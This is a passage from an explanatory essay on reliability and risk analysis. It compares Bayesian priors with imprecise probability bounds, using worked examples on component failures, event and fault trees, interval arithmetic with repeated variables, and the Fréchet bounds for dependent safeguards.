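The argument shows that a probability alone leaves something out, but not that bounds are the best way to supply it. Flage and colleagues themselves point out that the gap between analyst and decision maker exists whatever measure the analyst uses. They also concede much of the Bayesian objection. Suppose a quantity can take the values 1 to 5 and an analyst cannot say how probable the value 3 is. Giving a range from 0.2 to 0.5 requires two numbers instead of one, which introduces what they call a "double source of arbitrariness". The range means that the value 3 seems more probable to the analyst than drawing a particular ball from an urn of five, and less probable than drawing a particular ball from an urn of two. In Flage and colleagues' experience, assessors need a lot of training to think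 this way, and many wonder what they gain by it.

Bounds are easier to justify when experts can identify exactly what they disagree about. Suppose engineers agree that a seal fails with probability 0.01 at 20 °C and 0.2 at 0 °C, and that colder weather always makes failure more probable. They disagree only about how cold it will be within that range. They can all accept bounds of 0.01 and 0.2, because any distribution of temperatures within the range gives an average failure probability between those two values. The bounds come from knowledge the engineers share, although the interval may be very wide.

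When knowledge is poor and has no clear structure, Flage and colleagues recommend that analysts still give exact probabilities and describe the knowledge behind them in words. They class knowledge as weak if at least one of these conditions holds: the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are lacking, experts disagree or the phenomena are poorly understood. The analyst should also check how much the result depends on each assumption. For instance, if a study of a process plant assumes that leaking gas ignites immediately, the analyst can recalculate the expected number of deaths for ignition after 30 seconds.

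They would add bounds where experts already state their judgements as bounds. In their example, an expert gives upper probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 for the values 1, 2, 4 and 5 and says nothing about 3. The lower bound for each single value is 0. But 1 and 4 together have a probability of at most 0.5, so the analyst can conclude, without inventing a distribution for the expert, that the probability of 2, 3 or 5 is at least 0.5.

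The European Food Safety Authority is more open to bounds. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin (2021), in *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability*, report that since 2019 it has recommended expressing lack of knowledge as an exact or approximate probability. They argue that bounds can help experts who struggle to agree on one figure, and that a wide range can signal weak knowledge. They also note that experts sometimes give a range just to simplify the elicitation. A reader who sees only the range cannot tell whether it reflects weak knowledge or a simplified elicitation, so bounds need a description of the background knowledge too.

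### No failures in 1,000 trials

With data, it is possible to see exactly which choices the bounds avoid. Suppose a component has gone through 1,000 trials without failing, and the analyst wants its failure probability q. The usual priors for this problem are beta distributions. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to

q^(α−1) (1 − q)^(β−1)

and a mean of α/(α + β). After m failures in n trials, Bayes' rule turns it into Beta(α + m, β + n − m).

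Two priors are standard when little is known. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives an expected failure probability of 1/1,002, or about 0.0010, after the trials. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.0005. It comes from a rule that avoids the difficulty with the pipe, because the result does not depend on the scale on which the analyst measures q. Both priors have a mean of 0.5 and are meant to represent little knowledge, but the uniform prior gives an expected failure probability about twice as high.

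Walley's imprecise beta model replaces the single prior with a set. It describes each beta distribution by its mean t and by s = α + β, which acts as the number of trials that the prior is worth. The expected failure probability after the data is then

(s t + m) / (s + n)

If the analyst fixes s at 2 and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, the bounds before the trials are 0 and 1. After 1,000 trials without a failure, they are 0 and 2/1,002, or about 0.0020. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) applies a version with more than two outcomes to failures that disable several components at once.

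The model does not say what s should be, and the upper bound is almost proportional to it:

| Prior or set of priors | Expected failure probability after 1,000 trials without failure |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.0005 |
| Uniform prior | 0.0010 |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 1 | 0 to 0.0010 |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 2 | 0 to 0.0020 |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 10 | 0 to 0.0099 |
| Every possible prior | 0 to 1 |

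If the tolerance limit is 0.001, the component passes with s = 1, since the upper bound before rounding is 0.000999. With s = 2 the result is undecided, and bringing the upper bound below the limit takes about 2,000 trials without a failure. With s = 10 it takes about 10,000. The choice of s can therefore decide whether the component is approved, just as the choice of prior can.

An analyst cannot avoid choosing a prior by admitting every prior. One such prior puts all its weight on q = 0.5. A component with q = 0.5 would survive 1,000 trials with probability 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, which is tiny but not zero, so Bayes' rule still applies and leaves all the weight at 0.5. The same is true of any other value between 0 and 1. The lecture slides *Robust Bayesian statistics & applications in reliability networks* state the general result that if the bounds on everything are vacuous at the start, they remain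 vacuous whatever the data. The slides' remedy is a smaller set of priors that is vacuous only about certain questions, such as whether the next trial will fail. Walley's model with a fixed s is one such set.

The objection therefore holds for s but does not account for t. A Bayesian who accepts s = 2 must still choose a prior mean t. The uniform prior sets it at 0.5, but few engineers would expect a safety component to fail in half of all trials. A mean of 0.01 would reduce the estimate from 0.0010 to 0.00002. The bounds include both estimates, and the analyst has to judge only how many trials the prior knowledge is worth.

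### Two priors with the same mean

Bayesians can also use s, so they can answer Flage and colleagues that the strength of knowledge shows in how far new evidence moves a probability. A process about which nothing is known might have the prior Beta(1, 1) for its probability of success, and a coin that looks ordinary might have the prior Beta(100, 100) for heads. Both priors give a probability of 0.5 for the first trial. One success raises the probability to 2/3, or 0.667, for the unknown process, but only to 101/201, or 0.502, for the coin. After ten successes in a row, the probabilities are 0.917 and 0.524.

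Flage and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Lindley, to write the two probabilities as 1/2 and 100/200. They observe that this again takes two numbers, as bounds do. So a Bayesian can hardly object to bounds merely because they need a second number, and a defender of bounds cannot say that a Bayesian has no way to mark ignorance. The two approaches may still give the decision maker different information. A report that gives only 0.5 does not show the distinction, while the imprecise beta model with s = 2 gives 0 to 1 for the unknown process before the first trial and 0.333 to 1 after one success.

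### Uncertainty about the elicited prior

Bayesians also need a way to handle what experts leave unspecified. An expert typically states a few percentiles, and the analyst fits a standard distribution to them. Suppose an expert gives a failure probability q a median of 10⁻⁴ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻³. A lognormal distribution with these percentiles has a mean of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Without assuming a lognormal shape, the two percentiles allow any mean from 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.05. Nearly all of the upper figure comes from the 5% of the probability above 10⁻³, which could in principle lie at q = 1. If the expert adds that q cannot exceed 0.01, the largest possible mean falls to 10⁻³.

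Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in prior elicitations*, object that the usual practice forces the expert's beliefs into a convenient family of distributions and ignores all the other distributions that fit the same statements. They instead treat the expert's density as an unknown curve. The analyst starts with a prior that favours smooth curves and updates it with the expert's statements. The result is a range of plausible distributions with probabilities attached. Curves that put 5% of the probability exactly at q = 1 receive hardly any weight, although they count as much as any other curve in setting the bounds.

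This answers the complaint that Bayesians pretend to know the prior exactly. But it adds another prior, the analyst's, and someone has to decide how smooth an expert's beliefs normally are, so Bayesians have also moved a choice to another level. They can reply that smoothness is easier to judge than the chance of a rare failure, much as defenders of the imprecise beta model can say that s is easier to judge than t.

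### Choosing which component to test

Jason Aughenbaugh and Jeffrey Herrmann compared exact and imprecise priors on a practical question in the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Reliable Engineering Computing*, edited by Muhanna and Mullen (2008). Their system has three components and fails if A fails or if B and C both fail. If the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is

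P_A + P_B P_C − P_A P_B P_C

An engineer can afford 12 tests and has to decide which components to use them on. Aughenbaugh and Herrmann describe the prior knowledge with beta distributions, first with exact values of s and t and then with ranges. In one pair of scenarios, the values were as follows:

| Component | Exact t | Exact s | Range of t | Range of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 10 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 10 to 12 |
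| B | 0.15 | 2 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 2 to 5 |
| C | 0.55 | 10 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 10 to 12 |

With the exact priors, A accounts for 48% of the variance in the system's failure probability and B for 46%, which gives little reason to prefer one to the other. With the ranges, the system's expected failure probability lies between 0.22 and 0.46, a width of 0.24. If all 12 tests go to B, the width falls to between 0.11 and 0.15, whatever the results. If they all go to A, it ends up between 0.15 and 0.25, so it may not shrink at all. If they all go to C, it could widen to 0.31 if the results contradict what the engineer believed beforehand.

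Aughenbaugh and Herrmann, like Pilch, object that a uniform prior does not distinguish ignorance from knowledge. The difference matters to a design team because a colleague's expertise or a few experiments may remedy ignorance but would be wasted on a question that careful analysis has already settled. They conclude that imprecise probabilities give engineers more insight into the information they have and could collect.

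However, the comparison is not quite even, because the exact prior for B has a mean of 0.15, the bottom of the range that the imprecise analysis allows. If a Bayesian takes the midpoint of every range in the table, B contributes about one and a half times as much to the variance as A, and the Bayesian would probably test B first too. Much of the extra insight therefore comes from the information that B might be far less reliable than 0.15 suggests, although having to state a range did bring that information into the analysis.

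### Scoring experts who give bounds

Cooke's panels earned trust because the analyst could score them. The scores have to be proper, which means that experts do best on average by stating what they really believe. De Finetti's penalty has this property. If a forecaster's probability for rain is p and the forecaster states x, the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest at x = p. A forecaster who believes only that p lies between 0.5 and 0.7 has no such best answer, because stating 0.5 is best if p is 0.5 and stating 0.7 is best if p is 0.7.

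Letting the forecaster report the whole range does not solve the problem by itself. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that if the forecaster knows nothing about how the decision maker will use the report, the only proper score gives every report the same value, so the forecaster has no reason to be truthful. Earlier papers had reached similar conclusions, and one warned that scores for imprecise forecasts can reward false precision.

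Singh and colleagues also found a way around the result. The decision maker weights the distributions in the reported set, chooses the action with the best weighted result, and pays the forecaster a share of the gain. If the forecaster knew the weights, reporting the single distribution they produce would earn as much as reporting the whole set. The decision maker therefore draws the weights at random after receiving the report, and tells the forecaster in advance only how the draw works. As long as every weighting is possible and different distributions call for different actions, the forecaster does best by reporting the true set.

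Truthful bounds are therefore possible, but the decision maker has to say something beforehand about how they will lead to a decision, and the bounds do not determine that choice. The scheme also partly supports the Bayesian position, because any fixed set of weights turns the reported set into one average distribution. On each occasion, the decision maker then acts as a Bayesian would with that distribution as a prior.

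A Bayesian can check the strength of an expert's knowledge more simply if the event repeats. The priors Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both give a probability of 0.5 for one success, so no score on a single trial can distinguish them. For two successes in a row they give 0.333 and 0.251, and an ordinary proper score on pairs of trials rewards an expert for stating the right one. For an accident that has never happened, neither Bayesians nor defenders of bounds have such outcomes to score.

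## Repeated variables: an event tree that counts one uncertainty twice

Bounds that every expert accepts can still become too wide during calculation. Interval and p-box arithmetic work through a formula one operation at a time. If a quantity appears twice, the basic rules let it take a different value each time. The result then includes combinations that cannot occur, and a design that meets its limit may no longer appear to. A repeated quantity is the extreme case of a connection between quantities in a formula. Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals*, report that many analysts reject interval methods because these methods ignore such connections.

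### Two branches and one unknown probability

An event tree sets out the ways in which an incident can develop. Suppose that an incident follows branch 1 with probability p and branch 2 with probability 1 − p. The safety system fails with probability 0.01 on branch 1 and 0.03 on branch 2, and engineers know only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The overall failure probability is

P(failure) = 0.01p + 0.03(1 − p)

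Interval arithmetic evaluates each term separately. The first term lies between 0.002 and 0.008. Since 1 − p also lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the second lies between 0.006 and 0.024. The sum therefore lies between 0.008 and 0.032, and the result is undecided because this interval contains the tolerance limit of 0.03.

But to reach 0.032, p would have to be 0.8 in the first term and 0.2 in the second, which would give the two branches a total probability of 1.6. Collecting the terms in p gives

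P(failure) = 0.03 − 0.02p

Now p appears only once. The bounds are 0.014 and 0.026, and the system complies.

An engineer would notice in a tree this small that an average of 0.01 and 0.03 cannot be 0.032, but the same error is much harder to see in a tree with hundreds of branches. The error cannot arise if every variable appears only once and the formula is continuous, because interval arithmetic then gives the exact range. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) calls this result, which Ramon Moore published in 1966, the fundamental theorem of interval arithmetic.

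### The workshop formula with intervals only

The formula from the Sandia workshop, y = (a + b)^a, is harder to repair. In its simplest version, a is between 0.1 and 1, b is between 0 and 1, and neither has a distribution. The base a + b then ranges from 0.1 to 2 and the exponent from 0.1 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives bounds of 0.1 and 2 for y. The lower bound is 0.1¹, which requires a to be 0.1 in the base and 1 in the exponent.

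Warren (2015), in *Computing with Epistemic Uncertainty*, finds the true minimum with calculus. A larger b always makes y larger, so the minimum is at b = 0, where y = a^a. The logarithm of y is then a ln a, and its slope, ln a + 1, is zero at a = 1/e, or about 0.37, where y is 0.69. The upper bound of 2 is correct because y reaches it at a = b = 1, so the exact range is 0.69 to 2.

An analyst who tried only the ends of the two ranges would make the opposite error. The four combinations give 0.79, 1, 1.01 and 2, so the analyst would miss every value between 0.69 and 0.79.

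### Rewriting the formula

Rewriting a formula takes almost no computation, but someone has to find the right form. Gray, de Angelis and Ferson (2023), in *Towards an automatic uncertainty compiler*, want software to find it. Some cases are easy, such as replacing ab + ac with a(b + c), while others need a trick, such as replacing (x + y)/(1 − xy) with tan(arctan x + arctan y). Many formulas have no convenient form without repetition, and *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase of the interval discrete Fourier* (2022) notes that polynomials are generally hard to rearrange this way. When a rearrangement removes one repetition but creates another, Gray and colleagues suggest evaluating both forms and keeping only the overlap of the results.

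The event tree needs this as soon as its failure probabilities are uncertain too. Suppose branch 1 fails with a probability f₁ between 0.005 and 0.015, and branch 2 with a probability f₂ between 0.02 and 0.04:

| Calculation | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| p f₁ + (1 − p) f₂, term by term | 0.005 to 0.044 |
| f₂ − p(f₂ − f₁), term by term | −0.008 to 0.039 |
| Overlap of the two | 0.005 to 0.039 |
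| Exact range | 0.008 to 0.035 |

The overlap is narrower than the range from either form but still too wide. Because f₂ is always larger than f₁, raising p always lowers the failure probability. Raising f₁ or f₂ always increases it, so two evaluations of the formula give the exact range. The limit of 0.03 still lies inside that range. Better arithmetic cannot narrow the range further, because the remaining width comes from what the engineers do not know.

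### Splitting the ranges or searching them

When an analyst can neither rewrite the formula nor establish such a pattern, a computer can cut the range of the repeated variable into pieces, apply interval arithmetic to each piece and combine the results. Within a narrow piece, the two appearances of the variable cannot differ by much. For (a + b)^a, splitting the range of a into equal pieces gives these lower bounds:

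| Pieces | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.617 |
| 90 | 0.685 |
| 900 | 0.6915 |
| Exact | 0.6922 |

The bound is never too high, so the analyst can stop at any point and still have a valid answer. But the work multiplies with each repeated variable. Splitting each of five variables into ninety pieces gives 5.9 billion combinations.

An alternative is to search the ranges for the inputs that give the smallest and largest outputs. The documentation of pyuncertainnumber, a current software library for calculations with intervals and p-boxes, compares the two methods on x(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1, where the true maximum is 0.25. In the library's *Interval dependency*, splitting into 5,000 pieces gives 0.2501, while a search gives 0.24999998 with fewer evaluations. The search result is closer, but it is not an upper bound because it is slightly below the maximum.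 The gap can be larger, as in the library's *Propagation of epistemic uncertainty*, where a genetic algorithm returns 13.02 to 147.76 for a function with a range of 13 to 148.

*Bounding the Failure Probability Range of Polynomial Systems Subject to P-box Uncertainties*, by Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, combines splitting and searching so that the result remains a bound. They divide the possible inputs into boxes and classify each box as certainly safe, certainly failing or unresolved. They then search the p-boxes for the distributions that give the highest and lowest failure probabilities. Counting the unresolved boxes as failures gives an upper bound, and counting them as safe gives a lower bound. If the upper bound is below the tolerance limit, the analyst can accept the design without further splitting. In an example with two inputs, the bounds became very tight after about 4,000 boxes.

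### Tracking which values go together

The arithmetic can also track which values can occur together. In the original event tree, 0.01p is highest exactly when 0.03(1 − p) is lowest. Ferson and Kreinovich call this opposite dependence, and their rule for it adds the top of one interval to the bottom of the other. This gives the exact bounds, 0.008 + 0.006 = 0.014 and 0.002 + 0.024 = 0.026, without rewriting the formula.

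In longer calculations, the record must be kept through several operations. Gray, De Angelis and colleagues (2021), in *What's Z−X, when Z = X+Y?*, take X and Y between −1 and 1 and add them to get Z, which lies between −2 and 2. Subtracting X from Z should return Y, but interval arithmetic gives −3 to 3. Their method cuts the range of X into narrow strips, works out which values of Z can occur with each strip, and subtracts using only those combinations. In a version of the problem that excludes some pairs of X and Y, the method gives −1.08 to 1.08 on a grid of 200 by 200 cells. For n strips it needs roughly n operations, compared with n² for treating every cell separately.

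For p-boxes, the record must also include probabilities. Gray, De Angelis and colleagues use a copula, a function that describes how two random quantities vary together, separately from their individual distributions. When X and Y were independent and uniform, tracking the copula of Z and X recovered the distribution of Y with a small numerical error. *Rigorous Roundoff Error Analysis of Probabilistic Floating-Point Computations* (2021) instead uses a logic solver to find combinations of intervals that cannot occur, and assigns them probability zero.

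Tracking takes memory and computing time, because every intermediate result must carry information about the quantities it came from. Software may also be unable to determine what the programmer meant. As Gray and colleagues point out, the line "c = a" could mean that c is the same quantity as a, or that it is another quantity with the same uncertainty. If a is the strength of a bolt, c might be the strength of the same bolt, so that a − c is zero, or the strength of a second bolt of the same type, which may differ.

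### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

An event-tree formula is linear in each probability separately, as long as no path uses the same probability twice. Its minimum and maximum then occur with each probability at one end of its range, so an analyst could find them by trying every combination of ends. Three uncertain probabilities give 8 combinations, but 30 give more than a billion.

No known shortcut works for all formulas. Kreinovich, Berleant and colleagues note that computing the exact range is NP-hard even for quadratic functions. A fast method for doing so would also provide fast methods for a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one. Accepting a small error does not remove the difficulty, as the title of *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard* indicates. However, the difficulty comes from the number of variables. *On the Exponentiation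 of Interval Matrices* (2009) points out that finding the range of a polynomial to a given accuracy is no longer NP-hard once that number is fixed.

Repeated variables are not the only source of difficulty. Kreinovich and Ferson show in *Computing Best-Possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum of Several Variables* that computing these bounds is NP-hard even for a plain sum when nothing is known about how its terms depend on each other. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026) prove in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* that the same is true of George Boole's 1854 problem of bounding the probability that at least one of several events occurs, given the probabilities of some of their combinations. These results concern the hardest cases, and many risk formulas are much easier because increasing any one input can only raise the result or only lower it.

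### What sampling gets right and what it misses

Monte Carlo sampling avoids the fault. Each run draws one value of p and uses it throughout, so the failure probability in the original event tree always falls between 0.014 and 0.026, however the analyst writes the formula. With a uniform distribution for p, 10,000 runs estimate the mean of 0.02 to within about 0.0001.

This gives Bayesians a clear case of bounds that are wider than the evidence warrants. Poor inputs could justify the vacuous bounds for the pipe, but the engineers with the event tree know enough to rule out everything above 0.026. In the discussion printed with Ferson and Siegrist's paper, Ferson conceded that repeated variables are still a challenge, for instance in solving differential equations, where successive steps reuse the same uncertain quantities.

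A better defence is that the arithmetic is at fault, not the use of bounds. No distribution for p between 0.2 and 0.8 gives a failure probability above 0.026, so the credal set itself has the right upper bound. Exact distributions have the same problem if an analyst combines them one operation at a time. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that X + X exceeds 1.8 is 0.1. Treating the two appearances of X as independent gives 0.02, a fifth of the correct value. Making no assumption about their dependence gives bounds of 0 and 0.2, which are wide but contain the right answer. Chen and Ferson (2025), in *Imprecise uncertainty management with uncertain numbers to facilitate trustworthy computations*, make no assumption about dependence by default in pyuncertainnumber.

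Bounds that are too wide can leave a safe design undecided, but they cannot pass an unsafe one. Sampling could pass one because it can miss the extremes, as Pilch's simulations did. Gray, de Angelis and Ferson consider five quantities between 0 and 1 whose sum becomes dangerous at 4.5. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 5. A million runs with independent uniform distributions put the probability of danger at 0.00025, and the largest sum among that many runs would typically be only about 4.8. With ten such quantities, the largest sum would typically be about 8.9 out of a possible 10. As in the Sandia problem, whether the extremes matter depends on the requirement. A Bayesian can add that leaving a safe design undecided also has drawbacks.

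The protection that wide bounds offer also depends on correct arithmetic. The second Sandia problem concerns a mass on a spring under a periodic force. Its output is

D = k / √( (k − mω²)² + (cω)² )

where k is the stiffness of the spring, m the mass, c the damping and ω the frequency of the force. Warren's intervals put k − mω² between −87 and 190. Warren then squares the two ends, which gives 7,569 to 36,100, although the interval contains 0 and the square can therefore be 0. The resulting upper bound on D is 2.63. Squaring correctly raises it to 23, which is too wide because k and ω both appear twice. The true maximum is 8.46, at m = 12, c = 5, ω = 3.5 and k of about 149, close to the value of roughly 8 that Warren lists for *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers*. A hundred random runs with uniform inputs would almost certainly have produced a value above 2.63 and exposed the mistake.

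## Unknown dependence: two safeguards that may fail together

To calculate the probability that two events both occur, an analyst needs to know how they are related, and better arithmetic cannot replace that information. Suppose a plant has an accident only if two safeguards fail in the same emergency, and each fails with probability 0.01. The probability of an accident in an emergency could be one in 10,000, one in 100 or even zero, depending on how often the two fail together. Ferson and Siegrist point out that the AND operation in a risk model has bounds but no definite result until someone specifies the dependence between the events.

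### Bounds for AND and OR

Let a and b be the probabilities of events A and B. If the events are independent, the probability that both occur is ab. Without any assumption about dependence,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b)

These are the Fréchet bounds, which Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 to be the best possible. The upper bound for AND holds because two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The lower bound is above zero only if a and b sum to more than one, which forces the events to overlap.

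If the two safeguards fail independently, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴. If their dependence is unknown, the Fréchet bounds on that probability are 0 and 0.01. The probability that at least one fails is much less sensitive to dependence, lying between 0.01 and 0.02, with a value of 0.0199 under independence. Dependence therefore matters most where an accident requires several failures at once, and designers add a second safeguard so that an accident will require both to fail.

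The joint probability can also be written as

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability that the second safeguard fails when the first has failed. Independence sets this number at 0.01. The Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to 1.

### When a tenth of the failures have a shared cause

Engineers often have reason to expect a joint failure probability well above 0.01. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) list fire, flooding, humidity, vibration and a common manufacturing history among the causes that can disable several components at once. They note that these causes often outweigh random hardware failures in engineering practice.

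A simple model assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable both, and that the remaining failures occur independently. If each safeguard fails with probability q, then approximately

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the joint probability is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is about eleven times its value under independence. Even if only one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the joint probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly double its value under independence.

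Now suppose the owner adds a third safeguard, which also fails with probability 0.01, and an accident requires all three to fail:

| Assumption | Two safeguards | Three safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| A tenth of failures have a shared cause | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| None | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 |

If the safeguards fail independently, the third makes an accident a hundred times less probable. In the common-cause model, it reduces the probability by only about 7%, because a shared cause disables all three. The third safeguard would help more if some shared causes disabled only two. It does not change the Fréchet upper bound.

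### A fault tree for a pressure tank

Ferson, Nelsen and their co-authors also show the effect of dependence in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of component failures. In their example, a pump fills a tank with compressed air. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens and a relay cuts the power to the pump. If the pump is still running after 60 seconds, a timer is supposed to shut the system down. The tank ruptures under the following condition:

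T or K2 or [S and (S1 or K1 or R)]

Each letter stands for the failure of one component, with these probabilities each time the system runs:

| Component | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Tank, T | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pump relay, K2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pressure switch, S | 10⁻⁴ |
| On-switch, S1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shutdown relay, K1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Timer relay, R | 10⁻⁴ |

The pressure switch and the timed shutdown are two safeguards like those above. If all failures are independent, both fail with a probability of only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, and nearly all of the risk comes from the tank and the pump relay, either of which can cause a rupture by itself. Ferson and colleagues compare this calculation with three others:

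| Assumption about dependence | Probability of rupture |
|---|---|
| All failures independent | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A mixture, with a weak correlation between pressure switch and shutdown | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ at both ends, to two digits |
| The same mixture, but nothing known about pressure switch and shutdown | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Nothing known about any dependence | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the mixture, the tank fails independently of everything else, the shutdown and timer relays fail together as often as their probabilities allow, and there is no assumption about the pump relay. Almost all of the widening in the last two rows comes from a single AND operation.

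If the tolerance limit is 10⁻⁴, the tank passes if we assume independence, and the result is undecided if we don't. To settle it, the engineers need to find out how often the shutdown fails when the pressure switch fails. The tank and the pump relay contribute at most 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the total can exceed the limit only if the shutdown fails in more than 65% of those cases. An engineer who is sure that the shutdown works in at least half of them gets an upper bound of 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ and can approve the design without assuming independence anywhere.

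### Dependence that nobody believes in

A Bayesian can object that hardly any real safeguards would reach the Fréchet bounds. The probability that both fail is 0.01 only if the second safeguard fails every time the first one does, and 0 only if the two never fail in the same emergency. An engineer who knows the design, the maintenance schedule and the records of similar plants believes neither, so an analyst who reports 0 to 0.01 has left that knowledge out. An owner who relies on the upper bound also has no reason to install a third safeguard, however different it is from the other two.

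A Bayesian would instead put a prior on the shared fraction β. The joint failure probability is almost proportional to β, so the analyst needs to judge little more than the prior's mean. Any prior with a mean of 0.1 gives about 1.1 × 10⁻³ for two safeguards, whatever its shape. Some methodologists would go further and model the physical causes of dependence until only independent quantities remain. Ferson and colleagues reply that this can require far more knowledge than an analyst has. Their example is the risk that an exploding rocket booster starts a wildfire in the Everglades. The mass and surface area of the fragments are related, as are wind, humidity and the season, so the analyst would need one model of the explosion and another of the weather.

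Ferson and colleagues, who defend bounds, also say that many analysts assume independence even when they know it is false, for reasons that include mathematical convenience. *Distribution-free risk analysis* (Gray, Ferson and colleagues, 2022) calls the assumption "very widely abused" and cites a paper that treats people's height and body mass as independent. For the safeguards, assuming independence gives a figure eleven times lower than the common-cause model with β = 0.1. The Fréchet bounds show how much the assumption matters, since the upper bound is 100 times the independent figure for the safeguards and about four times for the tank. *Evaluating the Uncertainty of a Boolean Formula with Belief Functions* recommends the same kind of comparison for fault trees. Ferson and Siegrist regard bounding as a form of sensitivity analysis, so they think anyone who objects to it must also object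 to sensitivity analysis.

This is a good reply to analysts who assume independence by default. It is weaker against a Bayesian who has thought about β, because the disagreement is then about the evidence for the mean of 0.1. If records from similar plants support only a range from 0.05 to 0.2, the common-cause model gives bounds of 0.0006 and 0.0021. These are much narrower than the Fréchet bounds and do not require the analyst to choose a mean, but they rely on the same model as the Bayesian figure.

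### Adding partial knowledge

Engineers can sometimes say which way the dependence goes without knowing how strong it is. If two safeguards have the same manufacturer and repair history, the failure of one is a reason to expect the failure of the other. Positive dependence means that the events occur together at least as often as they would if they were independent:

ab ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

For the two safeguards, knowing that their dependence is positive raises the lower bound from 0 to 10⁻⁴ but leaves the upper bound at 0.01, because safeguards that always fail together are also positively dependent. This does not help the plant meet a limit, but it shows that independence is the most favourable case.

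Lowering the upper bound requires a limit on the strength of the dependence. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, let the analyst state a range for the correlation ρ between two failures, each coded as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not:

P(A and B) = ab + ρ √( a(1 − a) b(1 − b) )

Where this formula would give a value outside the Fréchet bounds, they use the nearest bound instead. For the two safeguards, the formula gives a joint failure probability of 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ, so a correlation ρ between 0 and 0.2 gives bounds of 0.0001 and 0.0021. The common-cause model with β = 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1.

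A correlation is easy to misread, however, because it can be defined in several ways. The weak correlation in the pressure-tank example is 0.15 on the scale of the Frank copula, a family of dependence functions. With that correlation, the probability that the pressure switch and the shutdown both fail is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. If 0.15 is instead the ρ in the formula above, the probability is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, over a thousand times higher. The choice of definition accounts for nearly all of the difference between two published results for the tank with slightly uncertain component probabilities. Ferson and colleagues give an upper bound of 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, and Miralles-Dolz and colleagues give 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ for a very similar mixture of assumptions.

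A Bayesian who asks an expert for a prior on the correlation has the same problem. It is safer to ask how often the shutdown would fail if the pressure switch had already failed. The two readings of a 0.15 correlation imply answers of about 0.015% and 17%, and an engineer is likely to have a view on which is closer.

### Dependency bounds for p-boxes

The question also arises for quantities with distributions or p-boxes. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked what one can say about the distribution of a sum when only the distributions of its two terms are known, and G. D. Makarov found the best-possible bounds in 1981. Williamson, in *Probabilistic Arithmetic*, developed efficient ways to compute such dependency bounds, partly because repeated variables make the intermediate results of a calculation dependent. If X and Y have p-boxes with lower functions L_X and L_Y and upper functions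 U_X and U_Y, the p-box for X + Y is

L(z) = the largest value of max(L_X(x) + L_Y(y) − 1, 0) over all x + y = z

U(z) = the smallest value of min(U_X(x) + U_Y(y), 1) over all x + y = z

If X and Y are each uniform between 0 and 1, these formulas give the earlier bounds of 0 and 0.2 on the probability that their sum exceeds 1.8. If X and Y are loads in tonnes on a beam that breaks when the total exceeds 1.8, at least one load must reach 0.9 for the beam to break. Each load does so with probability 0.1, so by the Fréchet bound for OR, the beam breaks with probability at most 0.2.

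The beam breaks most often, with probability 0.2, if Y equals 1.8 − X whenever X is above 0.8, because every large load is then part of a sum that just reaches the threshold. If the two loads are always equal, the probability is only 0.1. Ferson and colleagues therefore warn that a simulation with the largest possible correlations does not give an upper bound. Assuming positive dependence narrows the bounds from 0 and 0.2 to 0.01 and 0.19, which again barely changes the upper bound.

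Zero correlation is also a much weaker assumption than independence. In another example from Ferson and colleagues, two quantities each take the whole numbers from 1 to 25 with equal probability. The probability that their sum is below 14 is 12.5% if they are independent, but can be as high as 40% if they are merely uncorrelated.

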